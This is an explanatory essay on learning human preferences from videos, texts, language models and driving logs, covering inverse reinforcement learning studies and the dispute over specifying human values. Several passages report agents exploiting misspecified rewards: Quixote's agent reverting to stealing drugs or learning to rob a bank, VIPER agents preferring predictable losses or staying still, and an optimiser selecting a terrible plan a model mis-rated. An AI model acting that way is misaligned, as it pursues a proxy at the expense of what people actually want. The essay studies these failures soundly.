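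Robotics researchers have since built many such *progress models*, mostly on vision-language models, which process images and text together. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys them. *TOPReward* (2026) describes one of the simplest, which prompts an existing model to judge whether the robot has completed its task and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Without any training on those tasks, it tracked progress on 130 real manipulation tasks with several kinds of robot arm. The system in *Large Reward Models* (2026) learns from the order of frames in recordings and can compare two views of a scene, returning +1, −1 or 0.

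Time is a poor measure of progress when people stall or make mistakes. Someone looking for a screwdriver may make no progress for minutes, and someone who drops a cup loses progress. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, tests that contain only smooth, successful attempts cannot show whether a model measures progress or just elapsed time. *Event2Reward* (2026) therefore uses time in successful recordings to set the scale for progress, then adds comparisons from both successful and failed attempts. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) offers a benchmark for these cases.

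*Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) compared training objectives using the same underlying model, data and tests. An objective from 2015 could beat the current best ones, which suggests that much of the recent progress may come from differences in data and architecture rather than better ways of learning rewards.

Most of the newer models also receive the goal in words, such as "fold the towel", so they can estimate how close the robot is to finishing without inferring what anyone wants. The 2019 method at least had to find the goal in the video.

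### Rewarding whatever looks probable

A video prediction model gives a probability to each possible next frame. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained such models on expert videos and used their predictions to reward a new agent:

reward = ln P(next frame | frames so far)

VIPER rewards an agent most when its behaviour looks like something an expert would have done. It was tested on 28 tasks: 15 in controlling simulated bodies, 7 Atari games and 6 with a robot arm. The agent never received the true reward, but it came close to expert level at controlling the bodies and playing the Atari games. With the robot arm, it did better than an agent trained on the true reward, which in those tasks comes only after a long series of correct actions.

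The researchers also trained a model on videos of two different robot arms, then used the model's reward to teach one arm a task that only the other arm performed in the videos. The arm learned the task, so the reward did more than measure how closely each image matched a stored one.

When people follow the softmax rule, probability can stand in for reward if each action has only one possible outcome and different actions lead to visibly different frames. The probability of the next frame then equals the probability of the action that produced it. The logarithm of this probability, divided by β, is one of the reward functions that Cao and colleagues proved would explain the behaviour, the one in which v is zero everywhere.

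VIPER thus replaces T with the assumption that nothing happens by chance. When that assumption is false, the reward can favor the wrong outcome. For example, suppose a video shows people scratching lottery tickets, and one ticket in a million wins. A frame showing a win gets a reward of ln(0.000001), or about −13.8, while a frame showing a loss gets almost exactly 0, so an agent trained on this reward would try to lose. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that, when the training data involve chance, an agent may prefer states in which the model's predictions are most certain.

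Even without chance events, the most probable course of behaviour can be one that nobody follows. The researchers illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In ten flips, the most probable sequence is ten heads, which is five times as likely as any particular sequence with six heads. But 210 sequences have six heads, so six heads come up 25% of the time and ten heads only 0.6%. Similarly, if a man has tea on 60% of mornings and coffee on the rest, a butler who always brought the more probable drink would never bring him coffee. VIPER therefore adds an exploration bonus, which encourages the agent to match the variety in the videos. The agent's behaviour collapsed without it.

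The experiments produced other examples of probable but unwanted behaviour. The robot arms in the videos started slowly, so adjacent frames were nearly identical and the model gave a high probability to staying still. Agents trained on this reward hardly moved until the researchers used only every fourth frame. In the game Pong, the expert never conceded a point, so the training videos never showed a scoreboard with points for the opponent. Agents played more erratically after conceding a point, and covering the scoreboard made their play steadier.

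The researchers chose all these videos to show experts. For the simulated bodies, they trained programs on the true rewards and kept the best 50 of 1,000 attempts at each task, which removed the failures but required already knowing the goal. Ordinary footage isn't filtered this way. A model trained on film of a motorway at rush hour would assign a high probability to traffic jams, so an agent rewarded by that model would join them.

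### Asking which goal and belief explain a scene

*Inverse planning* takes account of what the person believed, unlike methods based on progress or probability. It first parses a video or text into a list of objects and actions, then infers which goal and belief would have led a sensible person to act that way. In 2012 Kitani and colleagues developed an early form, which they called activity forecasting. They labelled the regions of a filmed scene, such as pavement and grass, used IRL to infer which surfaces pedestrians preferred, and predicted where people would walk next.

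Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, tested a more ambitious version on 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things in a flat. They wrote 600 questions about the person's goals and beliefs, each with two possible answers. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table and heads for the cabinets. A text lists what is in the room and some of what she has done. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The method works as follows:

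1. A vision program turns each frame into a map of objects, and the language model GPT-4 turns the text into statements such as "the cupcake is in the microwave" and actions such as "walk towards the kitchen".
2. Another program combines the two and keeps track of what Emily could have seen, which determines how her beliefs change.
3. A smaller language model estimates how likely someone with a given goal and belief would be to take each action. It learned this from 1,000 simulated videos with recorded goals, beliefs and actions.
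4. The method multiplies these probabilities together and picks the more likely answer.

In symbols:

P(goal, beliefs | record) ∝ P(goal) × P(first belief) × ∏ [P(action | goal, belief) × P(belief | previous belief, state)]

Suppose Emily walks past a table with a wine glass in plain view. If someone who wants a wine glass would do this 5% of the time, and someone who wants a cupcake would do it 90% of the time, then her action is 18 times as likely if she wants the cupcake as if she wants the wine glass.

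The parser supplies the states and actions, and T is simple because the method assumes that the outcome of every action is certain. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review of such methods, describes the remaining assumption, which is that people plan optimally towards specific goals. This reasonably describes someone fetching a cupcake, but not Alice the procrastinator or Bob the smoker.

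People answered 93% of the questions correctly, and the best version of the method answered 76.7% correctly. GPT-4V, a leading vision-language model at the time, scored 44% on its own, which is worse than guessing. It did worst on questions where the person opened a container, closed it and moved on, getting only 4% right. Jin and colleagues suspect that it treated opening the container as a sign that the person wanted something inside. These scores are from early 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's models. The results from video alone are more relevant here. Without the text, the method's score fell to 61.2% and people's to 68.9%, so much of the success depended on a written account that already named some of the actions.

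The method can handle a version of the closed café. In some videos a woman is about to open a cabinet with no cupcake in it, and the right answer is that she thinks there is one. But the question states that she wants a cupcake. All the questions about beliefs state the goal, and some of the questions about goals state the belief. This removes much of the difficulty of inferring both at once, as Wei and colleagues' learner had to.

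Later systems need less manual design. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) replaces the hand-designed symbols with ordinary language and covers scenes with several people. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes its own hypotheses and selects the relevant mental states and moments. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) scales the approach to language models with 405 billion parameters. The method in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) was more accurate overall on the 300 questions about goals than other models that used only the text.

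These methods are still weak at parsing real video. The review of mental-state methods found only a few attempts to include video. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey of work on first-person footage, concludes that current models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions or the user's intentions, especially in long activities. *AffToM* (2026) does use real-world video, to study how people's emotions depend on their changing beliefs about one another.

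### What an unbroken vase reveals

The state of a room can be evidence of what its owner wants, even without a recording of her actions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a door. A vase stands in the way, and she forgets to say that she wants it kept intact. The robot has never watched her do anything, but she has lived in the room for some time and the vase is unbroken, which suggests that she wants to keep it that way.

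The robot treats the current state of the room as the last frame of a film that was never recorded. For each reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to that state, as with the film of the two pilots.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose Alice has crossed the room 20 times.

1. The robot considers two reward functions equally likely. In one, Alice dislikes breaking vases, and in the other she doesn't care.
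2. It uses the softmax rule and T to work out how she would walk. If she doesn't care, she takes a path through the vase on 10% of crossings, because it is sometimes convenient. If she does care, she does so on 0.5%.
3. The robot knows that a vase breaks when someone walks into it and stays broken. The chance that it survives 20 crossings is therefore 0.9²⁰, or 12%, if she doesn't care, and 0.995²⁰, or 90%, if she does.
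4. The intact vase raises the probability that she cares from 50% to 88%, so the robot walks round it.

After a single crossing, the probability would have been only 53%. If the vase had stood in a corner that Alice never needed to cross, it would have survived regardless of what she wanted, so the robot would have learned nothing from seeing it intact.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on six tasks in small grid worlds, and it succeeded in five. In one, the robot received no instructions. It found two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. In another, a toy train was running and one of two spare batteries was gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running and gave it the other battery when it needed one. Two simpler methods, which discouraged the robot from changing the room or closing off future possibilities,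 would not use the battery unless the instructions rewarded keeping the train going. The method failed in the sixth task, where the robot broke a vase that was in its way but far from Alice's route.

Some of the inferred rewards were wrong even when the robot behaved well. The robot concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because using up a battery to run a train looks much the same as wanting to get rid of it. The result can also depend on how long the robot assumes Alice has been there. If she has picked two apples, the robot may infer that she likes apples if it assumes she has been there a few minutes, but that she hardly cares about them if it assumes a long time, since she could have picked many more.

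The method replaces a record of Alice's actions with the softmax rule and a known T. T matters because, if a cleaner replaced broken vases every night, an intact vase would be little evidence of how Alice walks. Shah and colleagues note that, without T, it is hard to tell whether people created a feature of the world or it was already there. They add that people want oxygen in the air, but the method would not infer this because no one put it there.

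*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces the known T with learned models. One of them estimates the previous state from the present state and the action that led to it. By applying it repeatedly, a program can simulate a plausible past, then use IRL on it as if someone had recorded it. But one snapshot isn't enough to learn how the world changes. Shah and colleagues had suggested that a machine would have to learn this by acting, which is easy enough in a kitchen if some breakage is acceptable, but impossible for most historical events.

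### Who decides the right answer

These experiments fill in the missing information in different ways, but in all of them the researchers or their software chose the correct goal or reward in advance.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Where the right answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Isbell | How quickly an agent learned to reach a coin | The rules of the game |
| Escontrela and colleagues | Performance on 28 tasks | The reward built into each task |
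| Jin and colleagues | Choices between two goals or beliefs | The simulator that generated the behaviour |
| Shah and colleagues | How much of the true reward a robot obtained | A reward the researchers wrote |

This makes the tests easy to score and is sensible when the aim is a robot that can pour drinks, but it is weaker evidence about human preferences. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that a reward can improve a robot's performance without representing progress faithfully, because the result also depends on how the robot explores and learns. Choosing from a short list hides other errors. A method can correctly rank "cupcake" above "wine glass" when the list leaves out the possibility that Emily is tidying up or just restless. Jin and colleagues did add 40 videos in which three real people controlled the on-screen figure, but the researchers told them what to look for.

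Two tests of social norms come closer, because people judged what someone in a real video should do. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,853 multiple-choice questions based on first-person footage of everyday life. In one clip, the camera wearer's hiking partner is stuck in the mud. The wearer could step in to help, move away, or get to dry ground first and help from there. A language model drafted the options, two people checked which was best, and the researchers settled disagreements. The best model chose both the right action and the right reason 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people.

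That gap may partly reflect problems with the answer key. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review EgoNormia's answers and found that the reviewers often disagreed with them, mostly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, the official answer was to rake up the clippings, when the obvious next step was to carry on mowing.

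Li and colleagues therefore had models propose actions and support them with visible facts and reasons. They compared these proposals with those of human annotators for 190 clips. The combined score is low if any of the three parts of a proposal is poor, and the best of 12 models scored 0.385 out of 1. When two annotators worked independently on the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable and 0.61 on which one to take. Three other people each named a single action for 30 clips, and their answers matched the annotators' actions with an average score of 0.257. Li and colleagues caution that this is neither a limit on human performance nor a fair comparison with the models. It does show how much answers to an open question depend on who is answering, and a low score may only mean that the annotators' list left out a reasonable action.

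Both benchmarks measure what onlookers consider appropriate, which can differ from what the wearer wants. For example, the hiker may want to leave his partner in the mud. Neither benchmark compares its answers with the wearers' own accounts of what they wanted. A more direct test would be to infer a preference from the first part of a recording, then offer the same person a choice and see whether the prediction was right.

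## Stories, histories and language models as evidence of values

Text supplies much of what film lacks. A camera cannot show whether a hiker wanted to leave his partner in the mud, but a novelist can write that he did. Verbs separate actions from other events, so nobody will confuse "the pilot nodded" with a jolt of turbulence. If the narrator adds that the pilot hit back before he knew what he was doing, the reader learns that the blow was a reflex. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, proposes teaching machines from stories, partly because stories can describe what characters think, which nobody watching a demonstration can observe. Written dialogue also makes it clearer who is speaking.

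Writers also judge the actions they describe. Someone who writes that a clerk "stole" the money, rather than "took" it, both reports the action and condemns it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot separate what people want from how irrational they are without some assumptions about them. People often apply such assumptions to each other in ordinary prose, as in "he only said it because he was angry" or "she never could resist a bargain". A machine that learns from prose can pick up these conclusions, provided that writers mostly mean what they write and are mostly right about the people they describe.

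That proviso matters because a text is itself something a person did, for reasons of their own. The formula for the film of the two pilots has a counterpart here:

P(text | R) = [the sum, over possible events, of P(text | events, author) × P(events | R)]

R is the reward function of the person described in the text, but the first term depends on what the author knew, wanted and expected readers to think. Film-makers also choose what to show, but a camera records background details such as wallpaper whether or not anyone cares about them, while a writer has to decide to mention them.

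Suppose a former minister writes in his memoirs that he resigned on principle, and a reader thinks it equally likely that he was about to be sacked. A man who resigned on principle would write this 95% of the time, and a man about to be sacked might write it 70% of the time, so the sentence raises the probability that he acted on principle from 50% to only 58%. In a diary he expected nobody to read, a man about to be sacked might write it 10% of the time, so the same sentence would raise the probability to 90%.

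Invented stories are also evidence of the values of the people who tell them. Riedl suggests treating the protagonists of fiction as enacting the values of the culture that produced them, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. He mentions the tale of George Washington confessing that he had chopped down a cherry tree. The tale is almost certainly false, so it is little evidence of Washington's honesty, but the people who kept retelling it evidently admired honesty.

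### What writers leave out

Riedl writes that every story interesting enough to tell is, in a sense, an outlier. A news report of a bank robbery, for example, describes what made that robbery different from others. He points out that a machine could read any number of such reports without learning what all bank robberies have in common, because the reporters assume that readers know it.

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured this distortion by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. The phrase "were late" appeared 15 times as often as "were on time". The researchers also compared mentions of crashes with the number of crashes in the United States in 2006. The last column of this table gives the ratio of the two.

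| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | About 7,300 |

The comparison is rough because the text also covers other years and countries, but that could hardly explain why a plane crash gets 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

IRL infers that people value an option more if they choose it more often. If a learner mistook the word counts for a record of choices and applied the softmax rule with β = 1, it would conclude that people value murdering someone about 1.5 units more than hugging them. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, made a similar mistake when it concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in its data from that time were.

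How often people mention things in text is better evidence of what they care about than of what they do. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that the more people value something, the more likely they are to mention it, even when it is unsurprising. A report of a forest fire in California will mention the people killed and the homes destroyed, but probably not the chipmunks. A machine can't infer from this omission how many chipmunks died, but it can infer quite a lot about how much the writer expected readers to care about them.

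It is harder to infer values from what writers leave out. They rarely mention chipmunks, which few readers care about, or breathing, which people care about more than almost anything but take for granted. According to Gordon and Van Durme, people also hardly ever write down that they do things for reasons, such as getting food or avoiding suffering. A learner that judged importance by how often text mentions something would therefore underestimate some of the strongest human preferences.

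One way around this is to look for sentences that reveal what the writer expects. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. The same approach should work for preferences. "She turned down the promotion, although it paid more" implies that people usually want more pay. Riedl also recommends using children's books, many of which explain ordinary events such as a visit to the doctor, and paying people to write down what normally happens.

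Language models learn from the same skewed record by predicting the next word of a text. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that these models have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones than possible events from impossible ones. The paper offers reporting bias as one possible explanation, since text describes plenty of unlikely events but almost no impossible ones.

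Earlier studies found that small models exaggerate the reporting bias in their training text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects. Their results suggested that very large models, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, can overcome certain kinds of this bias. Colour is an easy case because anyone can check the answer by looking at the object, whereas there is no such check on how much people value keeping a promise.

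### Quixote and rewards made from stories

In 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented Quixote, a system that turns stories into a reward function. The university's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible. A reward for speed alone would teach the robot to rob the pharmacy, because that is the fastest way. People who tell stories about going to the pharmacy describe queuing and paying.

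Quixote works in five steps:

1. It takes a set of stories about one task and groups sentences with similar meanings into events, such as "John enters the bank". It discards sentences that fit no group.
2. It works out the orders in which the events can happen, including some that no single story contains.
3. It arranges the resulting plots in a tree, in which each path from the root to a tip is one acceptable way for the task to unfold.
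4. It matches the events to actions that are available in a simulated world.
5. It rewards an agent for each action that moves it along a path in the tree and charges a small penalty for every other action. The agent learns by trial and error.

The state includes the agent's position in the tree. Otherwise, an agent rewarded for entering a building could keep collecting the reward by walking in and out. Including this position also lets the right action depend on what happened much earlier in the story, which the usual definition of a state allows only if the state records those events.

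In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tested the system in Pharmacy World, a grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home either strong drugs, which require a prescription, or weak ones. The researchers wrote all 213 stories themselves. The stories produced a tree of 827 events, which the researchers matched to actions by hand. For each step along the tree, the agent earned 10 points multiplied by the share of stories containing that event, and it lost 1 point for every other step.

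After 200,000 practice runs, the agent never stole. It went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong drugs and went home. Medical examinations failed a quarter of the time in this world. When the first examination failed, the agent withdrew money and then tried the doctor, and when both failed, it bought the weak drugs.

The researchers then showed 83 people pairs of recordings and asked which agent in each pair behaved more like a human. In 108 comparisons with an agent that earned a reward only for bringing drugs home, people chose Quixote's agent 74 times and the other 20 times, and called the rest ties. Quixote's agent did worse against one that copied human players, losing 42 comparisons and winning 14, with 35 ties. The human players kept trying for a prescription before they went to the bank, while Quixote's agent switched between errands when that saved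 time.

The researchers removed one event at a time from the tree to imitate a failure to match that event with an action. Most of the resulting agents still behaved acceptably, but the agent went back to stealing when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs.

In a simplified version of the rewards, each step loses a point unless the tree rewards it. Suppose buying takes two steps, asking and paying, while stealing takes one. If the tree rewards paying with 10 points, buying earns 9 points and stealing earns −1. If paying is missing from the tree, buying earns −2, so stealing is better by a point. The reward function doesn't penalize theft itself. The forum post *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* reproduces a comment in which Riedl said that Quixote has not learned "do not steal" and "simply prefers to not steal" after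 emulating the stories. Vice quoted a similar caution from the original paper, that extreme circumstances might still produce "psychotic-appearing behavior".

*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) used 60 accounts of a bank robbery written by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers had to write simple sentences with one verb and no pronouns, and use two given characters, John the robber and Sally the bank teller. From these accounts, the system derived about 350,000 plots, most of which differed only slightly in the order of events. The researchers built a simulated bank with 97 possible actions, each with a short description in English.

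This time they also tried automatic matching. The program turned each sentence and each action description into a list of numbers representing the meanings of its words, then compared them:

similarity(event, action) = the average, over the sentences in the event, of cos(sentence, action)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. If the similarity exceeded a threshold, the action counted as performing the event.

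| Threshold | Plots left after matching | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | A robbery in which the police play no part |
| 0.7 | 52 | Nearly the same robbery as with matching by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | A robbery in which showing Sally the gun counts as many different events |

With the loosest threshold, even "John sees Sally" matched an unsuitable action, because the world had no action for seeing. The agents still met the researchers' test of success, which was to follow a plot in the tree, but the researchers admit that most people would find the behaviour unnatural. With a threshold of 0.7, the agents learned that the police had to arrive, even though the program had found no match for that event. Trial and error can therefore fill some gaps in a story, but in the pharmacy stories it led to theft.

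The same method kept one agent from stealing drugs and taught others to rob a bank. In both cases, the agents learned to do what happened in stories the researchers chose. Harrison and Riedl say their problem is fundamentally different from IRL. They build a reward function to keep an agent within the range of behaviour the stories describe, not to explain the characters' choices. Quixote therefore does not model why anyone wants the drugs. If the pharmacy were closed, an agent that took someone's illness into account could look for help elsewhere, while Quixote's agent would need a story about closed pharmacies.

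*Story Shaping* (2023) continues this line of work with agents that play text-based games, rewarding them both for completing a task and for how they complete it. It reports that, because stories are abstract, the method can fill in missing details and handle cases where an agent cannot act out the story exactly.

### Language models as models of authors

A language model trains on text of every kind, so it needs no simulated bank or list of 97 actions. Its training doesn't separate states from actions. Each word is an action when the author writes it, and then becomes part of the state in which the author chooses the next word. This can lead a language model to treat its own words as evidence, as with the model that opened the prize box.

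In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) explains how training a model to predict text could teach it about what people want. People write documents to achieve goals. A model never observes those goals, but it can predict the next word better if it infers what kind of person is probably writing. Andreas argues that language models infer properties of the likely author, including beliefs and goals, and that these inferences shape the text they produce. He surveys experiments that support this, but describes the models of the time as error-prone.

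An ideal version of the prediction would be:

P(next word | text) = [the sum, over possible authors, of P(author | text) × P(next word | text, author)]

Suppose supporters of fox-hunting write 90% of the articles about it and opponents write 10%. Opponents use the phrase "blood sport" in 30% of their articles and supporters in 1%. Once the phrase appears, the probability that the writer is an opponent rises from 10% to 77%, and the model's prediction for the rest of the article changes accordingly. Inferring the writer's views from the text works the same way as Bayesian IRL, with the article in place of the trajectory.

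On this account a language model contains separate estimates of the values of many kinds of author, and the text so far determines which of them it uses. Novels express the values of characters as well as those of the author. A humane novelist may write a convincing speech for a murderer, and to predict that speech the model has to represent what the murderer wants, what the novelist wants and how they differ. Representing these differences is useful for understanding people, but it doesn't settle whose values a machine should act on.

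How often a view appears in text also depends on who writes and how much. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, the 80 who like the mayor each write one letter to the local paper, while the 20 who dislike her each write ten. Then about 71% of the letters are hostile. A model trained on them would correctly predict that the next letter will probably be hostile, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that most villagers dislike the mayor.

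A model's average score for predicting moral judgements can be misleading. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people in one country and 100 in another whether some act is acceptable, and 90% say yes in the first country but only 20% in the second. A model that always predicts "yes" will be correct for about 84% of people overall, but only 20% of those in the second country. Scoring the model separately for each country would reveal this failure. But an assistant serves individuals, and a model could match the proportions in both countries without being able to predict which individuals hold which view.

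A low score can mislead too, because it may only mean that the model gave an answer some other group would accept, as in Li and colleagues' test of social norms. Surveys of stated values also measure what people say, which can differ from both what they do and what they would choose on reflection, as with Bob the smoker.

### Nine centuries of text

Values differ between periods as well as between places. A model that learned perfectly from the text of its own time would also learn that time's moral mistakes. *ProgressGym* (2024) warns that AI systems could then reinforce these mistakes and help to make them permanent. It proposes that machines should learn how moral views change, and provides 18 language models based on nine centuries of historical text for studying this. It sets three tasks:

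- PG-Follow tests whether a system can keep up as people's values change.
- PG-Predict tests whether it can anticipate changes that have not yet happened.
- PG-Coevolve concerns the feedback that arises when people influence an AI system's values and the system influences theirs.

Methods that treat values as fixed cannot be applied to these tasks. *ProgressGym* therefore provides two families of simple methods for comparison, lifelong and extrapolative algorithms, and a public leaderboard where researchers can submit better ones.

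The tasks address a gap in the usual form of IRL, which assumes one reward function throughout the record. But the views expressed in texts can change even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 80% of texts by clergy and 30% of texts by everyone else condemn some practice, and these rates stay constant. If the clergy's share of all texts falls from 90% to 10% over several centuries, the share of texts condemning the practice falls from 75% to 35%. A system that extrapolated this trend would predict a moral change, although the trend came from the spread of literacy.

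It is also unclear which changes in values count as progress. Testing a forecast against what later generations believed treats the later view as the right answer. Some changes came from reflection and are good evidence of what people want on reflection, but others came from conquest, fashion or the deaths of those who disagreed. A model cannot tell these apart using only the dates of the texts, though the texts may include the arguments that persuaded people.

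The feedback that PG-Coevolve addresses could eventually make new text worse evidence of human values. Suppose 60% of people hold some opinion, and an AI system trained on their writing always recommends the majority view. If each generation of the system persuades a tenth of those who still disagree, 86% will hold the opinion after ten generations. Each new system will be trained on text that supports the opinion more strongly, but only because earlier systems persuaded people. Historical text avoids this problem because it was written before such systems existed.

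### The dispute over specifying human values

Language models answer many moral questions sensibly, which has led to an argument about whether human values were ever as hard to specify as some researchers feared. Those researchers are Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a man wishes for a genie to get his mother out of a burning building, but specifies only her distance from its centre. The genie can satisfy the wish by throwing her out, though the man also wanted her alive and unburned, along with many other things he did not think to mention. Soares made the same point in a 2017 talk, using the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

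Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, should have changed MIRI researchers' minds about part of the problem. He distinguishes between a machine that understands human values, one that lets people consult an explicit measure of how good any outcome is, and one that cares about the result. A machine of the first kind may not provide such a measure, because it might lie or say nothing about the values it understands. Barnett claims that GPT-4 can openly tell people which outcomes are good or bad nearly as well as an average person can, so providing the measure looks easier than MIRI had suggested. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

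He attributes to MIRI the reply that the difficulty lies in making a machine act on its knowledge of human values, and that its argument was never about whether a machine could understand them. A sufficiently capable machine would obviously learn what people want, just as it would learn chemistry. Soares has written that he sees most of the problem as pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and choosing what to point it at as a smaller part. MIRI's 2017 research agenda compares this to people knowing that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but not giving up contraception as a result.

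Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected machines to understand human values and always thought that making them care would be hard. He cites evidence that MIRI also expected other difficulties. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In its writings on identifying values, MIRI named their complexity as a central difficulty. Barnett also reinterprets Bensinger's essay about a genie that "knows but doesn't care". The genie follows its programmers' written goal too literally and doesn't care what they meant, so the problem is partly that the programmers failed to write down the right goal.

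He suspects that MIRI expected machines to understand language only shortly before they surpassed people at nearly everything, too late for that understanding to be useful. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect models to reach the language ability of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early, and said this changed some of their views of AI.

Much of this dispute is about who predicted what, and Barnett himself says that the researchers' present arguments matter far more than their old ones. Studying what a machine can learn from books also cannot settle whether it will act on what it knows, even if it learns a perfect account of human values from them.

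A machine that can explain why the genie's rescue was a disaster has learned many of the things the wish left out, without anyone having to list them. This is evidence for Russell's hope that machines could build a general prior about preferences by reading. It is less clear how much of this GPT-4 learned by reading, because OpenAI also trained it on people's ratings of its answers. Judging a described outcome is also different from inferring what a particular person wanted from an account of what she did.

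The two sides also differ over how accurate the specification must be. Barnett considers an ordinary person's judgement a fair standard, since Yudkowsky's essay was about the wisher's own judgements. Some of his readers object that a powerful machine searching for the best possible outcome needs a far more accurate guide than a person answering questions does.

A language model that rarely misjudges plans can still lead a machine to choose a terrible one. Suppose a machine searches a million plans, of which ten are excellent, and the language model gives all ten top marks. The model also mistakenly gives top marks to one plan in every 10,000, and those plans are terrible. People who discussed a randomly chosen plan with the model would hardly ever notice the fault. But about 110 plans would get top marks, and 100 of them would be terrible, so a machine that picked one of these at random would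 choose a terrible plan 91% of the time. People could reduce the danger by having the machine consider fewer plans or by checking its choice themselves. Collecting more text would help only if it corrected the model's judgements of those rare plans, which people are least likely to have written about.

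## What logs of route choices and social media feeds reveal

Some companies already log behaviour in almost the form that IRL needs. A navigation app records which road a driver was on and which way she turned, and a social media company records which posts it showed a user and which ones the user clicked. These logs record actions directly, so nobody has to infer them from video or allow for what a narrator left out. Road logs partly justify Steinhardt and Evans's hope for computer logs, but feeds show that a lot can go wrong even when the log contains every click.

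### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues inferred route preferences from the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The researchers fitted the traces to a road map and split them at stops into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy.

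The map had more than 300,000 states, one for each stretch of road, and 900,000 actions, one for each way of moving on to another stretch at a junction. It also supplied the transition function T. Turning into a street always puts the driver in that street, so every action has one outcome, which an experienced taxi driver knows as well as the researchers do. The end of each trip supplied the goal, so the only unknown was why the driver had chosen that route.

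The researchers described each route by 22 counts, such as its miles of motorway and its number of hard left turns, and gave each count a weight θ:

P(route) ∝ exp(θ₁ × count₁ + … + θ₂₂ × count₂₂)

This rule compares whole routes, whereas the softmax rule described earlier compares single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the airport. One starts with a left turn, and the other two share a right turn before they separate. The softmax rule makes left and right equally likely at the first junction, so it gives the routes probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, while this rule gives each route a probability of one third.

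The model learned its weights from a fifth of the trips. The researchers then gave it the start and destination of 7,403 other trips and compared its most likely route with the one the driver took.

| Assumption about drivers | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| They take the fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| They follow the softmax rule at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
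| They follow the rule for whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The researchers could also express the weights in seconds of driving time. For example, the drivers treated each additional stretch of road, whatever its length, like 1.4 extra seconds of driving, so they slightly preferred routes made of a few long roads.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the same idea to the world's roads. Its map has about 200 million states, and its learner trained on 110 million routes that people drove while using the app's navigation. The largest reward function has 360 million parameters.

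The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route exactly. Worldwide, the fastest route was correct for 38.9% of car journeys. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and IRL raised it to 49.6%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested in nine cities, IRL raised it from 44.8% to 55.6%. The paper's headline gains of 15.9% and 24.1% are relative and amount to about 7 and 11 percentage points.

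Most of the gain came from using a more detailed reward function. In the nine cities, the new algorithm predicted 45.5% of car journeys with a simple reward function and 50.3% with the most detailed one. The older method of Ziebart and colleagues predicted 50.1% with the same detailed function.

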